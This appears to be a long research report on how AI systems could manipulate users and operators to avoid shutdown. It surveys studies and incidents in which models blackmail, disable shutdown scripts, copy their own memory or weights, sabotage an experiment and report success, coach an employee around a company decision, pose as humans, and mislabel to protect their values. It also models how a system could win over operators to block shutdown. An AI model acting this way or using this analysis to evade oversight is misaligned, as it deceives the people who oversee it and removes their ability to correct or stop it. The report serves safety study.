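Some commercial products pressure users who try to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, examined six apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. The researchers had a language model play the user, exchange a few messages with each companion, and then say something like "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies per app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. In some replies, the companion suggested that it would be hurt if the user left. In others, it hinted at something the user would miss or ignored the goodbye.

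The companions used at least one such tactic in more than 37 per cent of these conversations, according to the Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025). In records of real use, only about 11 to 20 per cent of users said goodbye before leaving. If the companions treated real users like the simulated ones, roughly 4 to 7 per cent of real conversations would include one of these tactics.

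De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on about 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, probably because people normally do very little after saying goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or controlling.

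A user who stays for another five minutes can still close the app, so this is weak evidence about shutdown. It is better evidence that a model can manipulate people without scheming. The company earns more when people stay longer, and a model that plays a devoted partner was trained on plenty of fiction in which devoted partners plead. Counting the replies cannot show whether they came from deliberate design, from training that rewarded long conversations, or from the role the model was playing. An operator using a similar agent at work might encounter the same pleading for the same reasons.

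### The protest over GPT-4o

In August 2025, users' attachment to one of the world's most widely used models affected a decision to withdraw it. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some under the slogan #Keep4o, and OpenAI responded within days by restoring GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when, by the company's account, only about 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day.

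Affection only partly explained the protest. A Syracuse University researcher analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign, as reported in The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. About 27 per cent showed emotional attachment, meaning that the people posting had named the model, called it a friend or experienced its removal as a personal loss. The study concluded that people protested collectively mainly because OpenAI had given them no choice about the change. Customers complain similarly when a software company removes a feature they rely on.

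The pressure came from customers, who could take ordinary steps such as cancelling their subscriptions, and OpenAI's managers decided how to respond. GPT-4o did not have to do anything. The case is therefore evidence about how a company behaves when many people want to keep a model, not about a model trying to avoid shutdown. OpenAI was also replacing an old product with a new one. If it had announced that GPT-4o was dangerous, fewer people might have objected and the company might have kept to its decision.

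Still, the protest helped keep the model available for another six months, which would be a very long time to leave a dangerous system running. The episode also shows how attachment could spread without anyone intending it. If companies retire the models nobody misses and keep the ones people campaign for, the remaining models will tend to be those that inspire attachment. Training may add to this effect. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on people's ratings of single conversations, and a friendly manner is most appealing in the first few conversations.

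Attachment can also turn people against the company that runs an AI system. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) studied Reddit posts by people who had lost an AI companion or seen it change. Many thought of the companion as separate from the company's software and servers. When the company added safeguards, some concluded that their companion was still there but the company was holding it back. Others reacted very differently to similar changes. If a company restricted a model for manipulating users, the users the model had influenced most might see the restriction as an attack on a friend.

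### Whether the reluctance is a mistake

In an August 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, then the head of Microsoft AI, treated this reluctance as misplaced kindness. He warned that developers would soon be able to build AI that seems conscious, whether or not it is, and that many people would be convinced enough to campaign for its rights and welfare. He saw no evidence that existing systems were conscious. He proposed that developers stop giving AI the features that create this impression, such as claims to have feelings or to suffer.

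The month-long study partly supports his view. People who had used the friendlier versions rated AI about 5 points more likely to be truly conscious, on a 100-point scale, than people who had used the colder ones. A single session had no such effect. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious. The steering vector had changed only the model's manner, so the people who became more inclined to believe AI was conscious had no better evidence than anyone else.

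Other researchers think the question is open and that some systems may deserve moral consideration. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025), which studies when language models choose to end conversations if given the option, describes substantial uncertainty about whether current or future AI has interests that count morally. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, looked for signs of such interests in 56 models, according to Allwork.Space's *Worrying New Study Shows AI Models Increasingly Acting Sentient* (2026). Most behaved as though some experiences were good for them and others bad, and they tried to end conversations they treated as bad.

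That finding is about behaviour, and a model trained on human writing would probably act this way even if it felt nothing, because people in stories and chat logs do. But a system that did feel something might produce the same words, so feelings are hard to rule out. An operator therefore can't determine whether a system has feelings by asking it, and a misaligned system could claim to suffer as a tactic.

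If some systems have interests, a person may have a real reason to hesitate before switching one off, but it would not follow that they should leave it on. Governments quarantine people during epidemics, even though people have the strongest moral claims of anyone, because the danger to others can outweigh those claims. The bad experiences in these studies also gave the models a reason to stop. Letting a model leave an abusive conversation respects its apparent preferences without weakening anyone's control over it. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* speculates that AI systems, like people, are more likely to misbehave when their situation conflicts with their preferences.

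Much of the moral difficulty comes from treating a shutdown as a death, as Bartneck's instructions encouraged people to do. But a developer can stop every running copy of a language model, keep its weights and the records of what it was doing, and start it again later. An operator who worries that a system might have interests can therefore stop it at once and leave the question of deleting it to people with more time.

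## Manipulation of the people who run an AI system

The people in the robot experiments hesitated to switch off machines that had no plan to stay on. A misaligned agent might try to cause the same hesitation. The obvious targets are its developer's employees, because they give it instructions, read its reports and can stop it. To succeed, the agent would need access to these employees and a tendency to manipulate them, and the developer's safeguards would have to fail.

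### What an agent could try on its own developers

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) considers a misaligned model working inside the company that built it, and sorts the ways it could manipulate an employee into three kinds. It could change the employee's incentives with a bribe or a threat. It could persuade them with arguments or by appealing to emotions and biases. Or it could deceive them by stating something false or leaving out contrary evidence.

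An ambitious engineer might help a model in return for a promise of wealth. Another might come to believe that the model has moral rights and campaign for its freedom. A model could also spend months helping with safety research, then ask for wider access to speed up the research and remind anyone who hesitates of its good record.

Dassanayake and colleagues argue that a misaligned model would probably try to manipulate employees of the company running it, partly because it would interact with so many of them. They think it would probably succeed within a few years unless companies build specific defences, and that success could be catastrophic. A manipulated employee might copy the model's weights to a server outside the company, where no operator could turn it off. Or the model might gradually convince staff that careful testing wastes time.

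Their case that a misaligned model would try to manipulate its overseers is stronger than their case that it would succeed. Most of their evidence for the second claim comes from models persuading strangers in debates and quizzes, and they acknowledge that nobody had tested a model that was trying to get its overseers to disable oversight.

They point out that a model never tires and can approach many employees, but each failed attempt might expose it. Suppose every attempt has a 5 per cent chance of working and a 20 per cent chance of being reported to the security team. If the model keeps trying until one of these happens, the chance that it succeeds first is 5/(5 + 20), or 20 per cent. If employees report only one attempt in a hundred, the chance rises to 83 per cent. Dassanayake and colleagues expect subtle attempts to look much like ordinary help, so reporting rates could well be low.

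### The blackmail tests

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 would try to avoid being replaced by pressuring a person. The model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and learned from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In the version of the test described in the model's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), Claude tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs.

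Critics objected that the test was contrived. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* describes simulations that push models into extreme decisions, and reports that experts disagree about what the results demonstrate. Anthropic planted the affair and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the 84 per cent rate is almost no guide to how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office. But the test does show that the model would use a person's secret against them without being told to.

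The test measured attempts, not success. A threat also seems a poor way to avoid shutdown, because it shows the operator that the system is dangerous. A calm but false progress report would raise much less suspicion.

Later models do better on the original tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic has reported substantial progress and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was zero. But when researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents the model's awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 7 per cent. The model may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test, though the suppression could also have disturbed its judgement in other ways.

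### Shutdown resistance and peer preservation

In most other tests of shutdown resistance, models interfered with software rather than people. In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research had models solve simple problems on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. In 2026, researchers led by Yujin Potter studied peer preservation, their term for one model resisting another's shutdown. Some models inflated the other model's marks, changed the shutdown settings or copied the other model's weights.

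Lynch and colleagues put newer models in simulated workplaces where another AI played all the people. The researchers kept adjusting the scenarios to find failures, so their results are much better evidence of what models can do than of how often they do it.

In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to accept a shutdown gracefully. When its operator ordered the shutdown, it copied its memory files to a public blog and asked readers to make copies. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it removed the visible one and secretly made another.

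In another, Gemini objected to an experiment because it believed the procedure would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent to training. The project lead overruled it. Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment openly, the team would notice and restart it. It therefore replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported a successful run, and it admitted this only when the project lead asked very specific questions. Although the sabotage was technical, Gemini chose it by predicting how the team would react, and a test of persuasion would miss this use of its understanding of people.

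Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs of this scenario and hid its actions in 11 of them. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, and it did so in one run. Most of the others sometimes blocked or changed the experiment but told the team.

In the clearest case of influence on a person, Claude Opus 4.5 was working as an assistant in a fictional version of Anthropic when it found evidence that the company was about to overstate a new model's resistance to misuse. It raised the problem with the team and then with the company's leaders, who reviewed the evidence and rejected its concerns. After the launch, it tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

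Claude then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher it described in its private reasoning as "scared but possibly willing to act". It gave her evidence she would not have found herself, told her that outside researchers were relying on the false result, and offered her every document it had if she decided to act. It also warned her about the risk to her job and said it would not ask her to sacrifice her career. Claude eventually helped her word a question to outside researchers to look innocent, and she posted it.

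Claude had a good cause, and Jenny had approached it several times on her own. But the company had made a decision and blocked Claude's own routes around it, and Claude got around it through a colleague whose state of mind it had assessed. Lynch told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that even with ethical motives, this was "clearly an example of AI out of control". An agent trying to avoid shutdown could do the same with an employee who already doubted the decision to shut it down.

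Nobody knows how common such coaching is. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to score it automatically, because each message looks reasonable on its own.

| Test | What the model did | Influence on people |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a new model (2025) | Threatened to reveal an affair | Yes |
| Scheduled shutdown of its computer (2025) | Disabled the script | No |
| Shutdown of another model (2026) | Gave false marks, changed settings, copied weights | Only through the false marks |
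| Order to shut down (2026) | Copied its memory files | Some: asked readers for help and hid a copy from its operator |
| Experiment on another model (2026) | Replaced the data | Only through a false report |
| Dispute over a safety claim (2026) | Coached an employee to raise it outside the company | Yes |

### Tendencies that training creates by accident

A model trained on users' ratings can learn to manipulate people without having any goal that a shutdown would threaten. Most users give high ratings for good help, but a few may also reward encouragement to do something harmful. If the model can identify these users, it gets the highest ratings by encouraging them and behaving properly with everyone else.

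In a 2025 study by Williams and colleagues, models trained on user feedback learned to give harmful encouragement to vulnerable users while behaving appropriately with others, according to Dassanayake and colleagues. The users were simulated, so ratings from real users might produce a weaker effect.

This selectivity makes the behaviour hard to find. If one user in 50 is vulnerable and a company checks 50 conversations at random, it has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Similarly, if a model's training rewards it whenever an operator approves its work, it could learn to give careful operators full reports and hurried ones reassuring summaries. This would make a shutdown less likely when hurried operators are on shift, even if the model had no plan to avoid one.

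Developers may not be able to predict such tendencies from the training data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for ordinary-looking data that changes a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. The search produced 6,575 small datasets that each induced one of eight unwanted behaviours, including resistance to shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who examined a sample identified the side effect 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 86 per cent for a leading language model.

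The search looked for such data on purpose, so it doesn't show how often developers come across it by accident. But Ye and colleagues cite a case where this did happen. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a business-skills dataset that turned out, after release, to have made the model more dishonest.

### Agents that approached real people

All the people in these tests were fictional. In a real incident that Lynch and colleagues describe, a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to try to get the decision reversed.

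A more serious incident began in July 2026 during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). As part of it, a Claude agent invented a second persona to win over a software maintainer. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

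The agent that approached the maintainer had first looked up the people who ran the project. It used several false identities and tried to persuade people to run harmful files. When someone confronted it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

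The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. In several cases, though, the outcome depended on one person being careful, with no technical barrier as a backup.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Some instructions were also faulty and led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge by permitted means, but some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. AISI could not establish how far the agents believed the people were real. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they are closer to a single case than to 19 separate cases.

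The incident is good evidence for part of the fourth step, because the agent deceived people although nobody had told it to. It did so to finish its task, with no sign that it was protecting itself. The evidence on the third step is mixed. The agents reached strangers they had no reason to contact, but they did not try to influence the AISI staff who could stop them.

Those staff stopped every run within an hour of learning of the problem, but the behaviour had gone unnoticed for three days. A general security monitor that did not depend on anything the agents reported eventually alerted them by detecting unusual network traffic.

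### Agents that pass for people

False identities could also help an agent inside a company. An operator who is unsure about a shutdown may ask for a second opinion, and an agent posing as a colleague could give one. AISI warns that people who don't know they are talking to an AI may share sensitive information more freely and trust its advice too much.

*RealityTest* measures whether models admit to being AI when someone asks. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues based it on how people actually ask, because earlier tests mostly used machine-written questions, in English and in text only.

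Whether a model admits to being an AI seems to depend heavily on its task. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight leading models working as agents. All eight hid that they were AI when instructed to, and seven claimed to be human without being told to when it helped with the task. A model that is honest about this in ordinary conversation might therefore still lie about it during a job. A company can fairly easily prevent this lie internally, because it controls the accounts and can label every message an agent sends.

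### Experts who kept the final say

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) begins with the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts. Each analyst used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate whether an advice programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended extending or ending the programme.

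The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible answers, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each choice, the agent was told to make the best honest case for one answer, which was picked by a coin flip. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

The analysts chose the agent's answer 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. When they already had a view and the agent disagreed, they switched 60 per cent of the time, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect.

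A fifth coin flip determined whether the agent favoured extending or ending the programme. This moved the final recommendation by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.069). But the agent's positions on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned this second analysis, so it needs repeating.

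Most analysts did not seem to notice the influence. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, while only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture. A company therefore can't find out whether an agent has influenced its operators just by asking them.

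The agent persuaded the analysts rather than manipulating them, since it told no lies and gave reasons they could check. Much of its influence probably came from speaking first. According to KIberblick, in 77 per cent of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. An agent can influence people in this way while knowing very little about them as individuals.

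Reviewing a suspicious agent involves similar choices, such as which hours of logs to read, what counts as breaking a rule, and which earlier week to use for comparison. An agent that influenced these choices might never need to argue against a shutdown. But the trial used invented data in a field the analysts did not know, and either answer was reasonable. Operators know their own systems better, and there is much less room for judgement when an agent is plainly attacking another company.

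Stopping experts from using AI would also make their analyses slower and less reliable. IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. The researchers suggest that agents should present the best case for both options, or ask for the user's view first. An honest agent could easily do this, but a misaligned one might present a weak case for its own shutdown, so at least some of the arguments should come from another source.

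An AI system's influence over its operators could grow the longer they use it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of automated systems weakens the critical skills that oversight requires, and that developers tell users to check an agent's work without giving them the tools to do it. Their position paper draws on earlier research, much of it on other kinds of automation. If they are right, an operator who has used a reliable agent for two years might be easier to mislead than a new operator.

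### How many people must agree

In the example of three reluctant operators, a shutdown was far more likely to fail when all of them had to agree. The number who must agree also matters when a system deliberately wins operators over. Suppose five operators oversee a system that has a 0.6 probability of winning over each of them, independently of the others. An operator it has won over will not vote to stop it.

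Suppose a system has an independent 60 per cent chance of winning over each of five operators. If any one operator can order a shutdown, the system must win over all five to block it, which happens 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵). If all five must agree, it needs to win over only one, and it blocks the shutdown 99 per cent of the time. If a majority of three must agree, it needs to win over three, which happens 68 per cent of the time.

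These figures assume that the five operators decide independently, an assumption that fails if one model advises them all. They would read the same summary of the logs, with the same omissions, so a message that reassures one is likely to reassure the others. In the extreme case, the message reassures either all of them or none, and the system blocks the shutdown 60 per cent of the time under every rule. The middle column of the table assumes that the operators all respond the same way in half of cases and decide independently in the other half.

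| Who can order a shutdown | Blocked if operators are independent | Blocked if they decide as one half the time | Blocked if they always decide as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one operator | 8% | 34% | 60% |
| Three of the five | 68% | 64% | 60% |
| All five together | 99% | 79% | 60% |

Giving each operator a separate copy of the model would not help much. KIberblick reports that when the agent in the analysts' study had no assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. According to IT之家, the agent's creators warn that if many teams use one model, they may reach a false consensus and safety reviews may become less independent.

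A second AI that checks the first may not be independent either. Lynch and colleagues had models judge whether another model had obeyed its operator. The other model had always refused on moral grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When Claude Opus 4.8 read that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label 74 per cent of the time. When the opposite label carried the penalty, it was wrong only 3 per cent of the time. Stricter instructions greatly reduced this effect, and it was mostly much weaker in models from other companies, though the researchers had chosen cases that Claude models were likely to care about. A monitor that sympathised with an agent's reasons for staying on might similarly fail to report it.

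Keeping one operator outside the shared channel restores most of the protection. Suppose four operators always decide as one, while a fifth reads only the raw logs and fails to order a needed shutdown 10 per cent of the time. If any of the five can order a shutdown, the chance that it is blocked falls from 60 per cent to 6 per cent (0.6 × 0.1).

Letting any one operator stop the system has the drawback of causing more false alarms. Suppose each of five operators independently has a 2 per cent chance each week of wanting to stop a system that is working properly. If one operator can stop it alone, the company will have a needless shutdown in almost 10 per cent of weeks, or about five times a year. If three must agree, it will have one roughly every 250 years. Each needless shutdown may interrupt a hospital or a bank, and after the third in a year a manager might start asking operators to be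 quite sure before they act. That pressure would make it easier for the system to talk them out of a shutdown, so the one-operator rule could gradually become less safe.

A company could reduce this drawback by letting any operator pause the system and requiring three to agree before it restarts. But if the operators learned nothing during the pause, the three the system had won over would vote to restart it, and a dangerous system would be running again in the same 68 per cent of cases. The pause helps only if the operators use that time, when the system can't send them anything new, to look at evidence it did not select.

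## How manipulation and social understanding are tested

Some developers test new models for persuasion and manipulation to find out before deployment whether a model can win over its operators. Academics and government institutes also run such tests. Most of the tests are about politics, money or health, so applying the results to an operator's decision about a shutdown takes some guesswork.

### Ranking a model's arguments against human ones

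OpenAI's ChangeMyView test uses posts from the Reddit forum where the Zurich researchers ran their covert experiment. A model replies to an opinion posted there, and raters score the persuasiveness of its reply alongside replies written by people on the forum. A model that scores at the 85th percentile writes replies that are rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply 85 per cent of the time.

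OpenAI's January 2025 system card for o3-mini placed o3-mini, o1 and GPT-4o at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. OpenAI defined clearly superhuman performance as a score above the 95th percentile.

The human replies came from forum users, so these scores don't mean that the models beat most professionals. The raters also aren't the people whose opinions the arguments are meant to change. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) point out in *It's the Thought that Counts* that a test like this can't reward a model for fitting its argument to the reader. A high score shows that a model can write a good one-off argument to a stranger. But an operator may have read hundreds of messages from the same agent. If its reports have always been accurate, the agent could have a lot of influence even if it argues only moderately well.

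### Setting one model to work on another

Two other OpenAI tests replace the human audience with a second model. In MakeMePay, the second model has some money and the first tries to persuade it to hand some over. In MakeMeSay, the first model tries to get the second to say a secret word without realising that this is the aim. OpenAI's February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5 reports that the model succeeded 57 per cent of the time in MakeMePay and 72 per cent in MakeMeSay. Its success in MakeMePay came partly from asking for very little, often two or three dollars out of a hundred.

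Tests in which a language model plays the target are cheap, and researchers can repeat them thousands of times without deceiving real people. A high score shows that a model can pursue a hidden aim over several turns of conversation. But Kowal and colleagues object that these tests use narrow, artificial situations and assume that language models respond as people do, which many researchers dispute. A simulated target can also change how the persuader behaves. When Google DeepMind ran its manipulation test with simulated people instead of real ones, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often.

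The objection is weaker when the agent has to get past another model, such as OpenAI's monitoring AI. An agent that could persuade the monitor would not have to persuade a person, and a test with a model as the target measures that ability fairly realistically.

### Asking whether a model will try

A model that fails to persuade one target might succeed with another, so Kowal and colleagues count attempts instead of successes. Their Attempt to Persuade Eval has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories, ranging from harmless facts to harmful proposals such as attacking pedestrians. One model is told to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, who initially rates their belief in the statement at 20 or less out of 100. A third reads each message and judges whether it is an attempt at persuasion.

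One of the categories is "undermining control", which covers persuading people to disable or bypass the mechanisms that keep AI in check, so the test is unusually relevant to shutting AI down. In August 2025, leading models attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories. On plainly harmful subjects, even the most cautious model did so in about a quarter of cases.

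*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) found mixed results for newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost stopped arguing for plainly harmful things. They refused requests about conspiracies and undermining control 15 to 20 per cent of the time, compared with roughly never before, so they presumably still complied with most. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including ones about mass murder.

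This tests whether a model obeys a user who asks for something bad. A model could refuse every such request and still mislead its operator to protect a goal of its own, while a model that complied might have no interest in staying on. Kowal and colleagues accept that a model that slowly builds trust with its overseers is a different problem, but they still see compliance as a serious weakness that may accompany misalignment. Compliance is also dangerous in itself, because an employee who wanted to keep a profitable system running could ask a model to write the case for leaving it on.

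### Google DeepMind's trials with 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) may be the largest published study of manipulation rather than persuasion in general. It tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on investing and one on health.

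Participants gave their opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, on a question such as how to divide a sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. About a third then read a set of cards that argued mostly for one side. The rest discussed the question with Gemini for at least five turns. Gemini always had a hidden goal of moving them towards one answer. In one version, its instructions also included using particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they did not mention the tactics and prohibited deceiving anyone or making things up.

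Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and could act on it by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or giving up part of a bonus to donate, invest or try the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were invented, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity was how often Gemini's messages contained any of eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. Efficacy was how much more often people changed their opinions or acted after talking to Gemini than after reading the cards. Another language model counted the tactics, but only in the policy conversations, where the researchers had checked its judgements against people's.

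Gemini used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of its messages when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had no such instructions. At the lower rate, about 37 per cent of five-message conversations would include a tactic if messages were independent of one another. The real figure is probably lower, because the tactics are likely to cluster in certain conversations.

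| Subject | Opinions, compared with the cards | Actions, compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of Gemini changed more | More people willing to sign a petition, no clear effect on donations |
| Investing | Both versions changed more | More people put in their own bonus, no clear effect on seeking advice |
| Health | The version told to manipulate reversed more opinions; the other strengthened fewer | No clear effect |

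Although the instructions more than tripled the use of tactics, the two versions of Gemini usually had about the same effect on people. People changed their opinions less when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked some other group or tried to make them doubt their surroundings. None of the tactics was significantly correlated with what people did. These findings are only correlations, and Gemini may have turned to fear and guilt when people were already resisting.

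This means that if a model appeals to guilt and fear less often, that is poor evidence that it has less influence. Training might remove the tactics that put people off and leave the ones that work. A low rate is still worth having, since manipulating someone wrongs them even when it fails.

The weak result in health may have had several causes. Participants found Gemini repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because of its built-in caution about medical subjects. The cards were also more effective in health, where participants thought they were reading reviews from a focus group. Because the cards were one-sided in every subject, the study measures what a conversation adds to one-sided written material. A comparison with no argument at all would presumably have produced larger effects.

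People in India responded differently from people in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, though not always in the same direction. In the policy and health experiments, they strengthened their opinions less but were more willing to act. A company with operators in several countries could easily draw the wrong conclusion from testing in only one. Akbulut and colleagues also found that results in one of the three subjects didn't predict results in the others well, so these findings may not apply to a fourth, shutting down an AI system.

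### How test results enter decisions

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the model abilities that would make the company take extra precautions. The new threshold, which Google DeepMind (2026) calls exploratory, covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it, though Google has since released stronger models. Gemini 3 Pro did go along with almost every request in the Attempt to Persuade Eval, but that eval measures whether a model tries to persuade, while the threshold depends on how much it can achieve.

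The threshold covers people misusing a model. The same update to the framework dealt separately with misaligned models that might interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. An agent that talked its operator out of a shutdown would belong in both categories, and if a company assigns the two categories to different teams, neither might test for it.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the four risks it tracked under its Preparedness Framework. It had previously rated some models as a medium risk for persuasion. It said it would instead handle the problem through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse after release.

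Those measures make some sense for election propaganda, which needs an account and an audience. They do little about an agent that misleads the staff of the company running it, because there is no customer to ban. OpenAI now defends against that mostly with alignment training and monitoring. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI calls alignment the main way to prevent misbehaviour and says it has extended its monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools.

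Anthropic published its own measurements of persuasiveness in 2024, but it has no separate threshold for persuasion. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* considers three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Manipulation of staff would come under misalignment, where the risk depends on whether a model could and would act covertly. A model's score in a debate about public policy has little bearing on that.

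European rules address manipulation most directly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Its definition includes influencing "high-stakes decision-makers", which seems to cover an operator with authority over a dangerous system. Akbulut and colleagues note that the Act itself bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in a test, so they have to measure milder effects and leave regulators to judge what the results imply.

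Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine their developers, according to The Next Web. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, has no legal force, but it lists persuasion among the abilities that could help an AI system escape human control. Company frameworks tend to treat persuasion and loss of control separately.

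### Arguing that a model is unable to manipulate

Dassanayake and colleagues, who described how a misaligned model might manipulate its developer's staff, also set out how a company could argue that its model is safe. One way is to show that the model is unable to manipulate its operators. Suppose that any model with this ability would do well on a certain test. If the company's model does badly however hard the testers try to get a good score from it, then it probably lacks the ability. This inability argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to know the model's goals.

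Developers can test for manipulation itself or for a skill it seems to require, such as theory of mind. The second kind of test is cheaper but risky to rely on. For example, o3 failed against the rational program in MindGames but still persuaded real people, so persuasion didn't require the skill it lacked. A company that had treated the failure as proof that o3 couldn't persuade people would have been wrong.

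A low score may also mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability, since a better prompt or a program that picks the best of several drafts can raise the score a lot. A test with a plain prompt and no such help gives a lower limit on what the model can do. The model may perform much better if an outsider steals it and uses it, or if it runs as an agent with months to practise on the same operators.

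Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, since the model itself may hold back. Anthropic measures it using tools that read a model's internal activity. A judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10 for how far the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or higher, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

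The complaint seems fair, because recognizing a test could change a model's behavior in either direction. The model might behave unusually well to please the examiner, or worse because it reasons that blackmail can't hurt a fictional engineer. Suppressing this awareness and rerunning the test gives some idea of the direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail more often after researchers suppressed its awareness.

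A small calculation shows what awareness could do to an inability argument. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model can manipulate operators. It has a test that exposes such a model 90 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the model shows no sign of the ability, the chance that it has it falls to about 2 per cent. But suppose a capable model would recognise the test 43 per cent of the time and then hide what it can do. The test now exposes it only 51 per cent of the time, and the same clean result leaves a chance of about 11 per cent. (The 43 per cent is borrowed from Mythos 5.2 only for illustration. Nothing in that figure implies that the model hides abilities.)

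Repeating a test helps if the model recognises it as a test on some runs but not others, because a single miss is enough to expose behaviour the model otherwise hides. If something in the scenario reliably reveals that it is a test, a hundred runs are hardly better than one.

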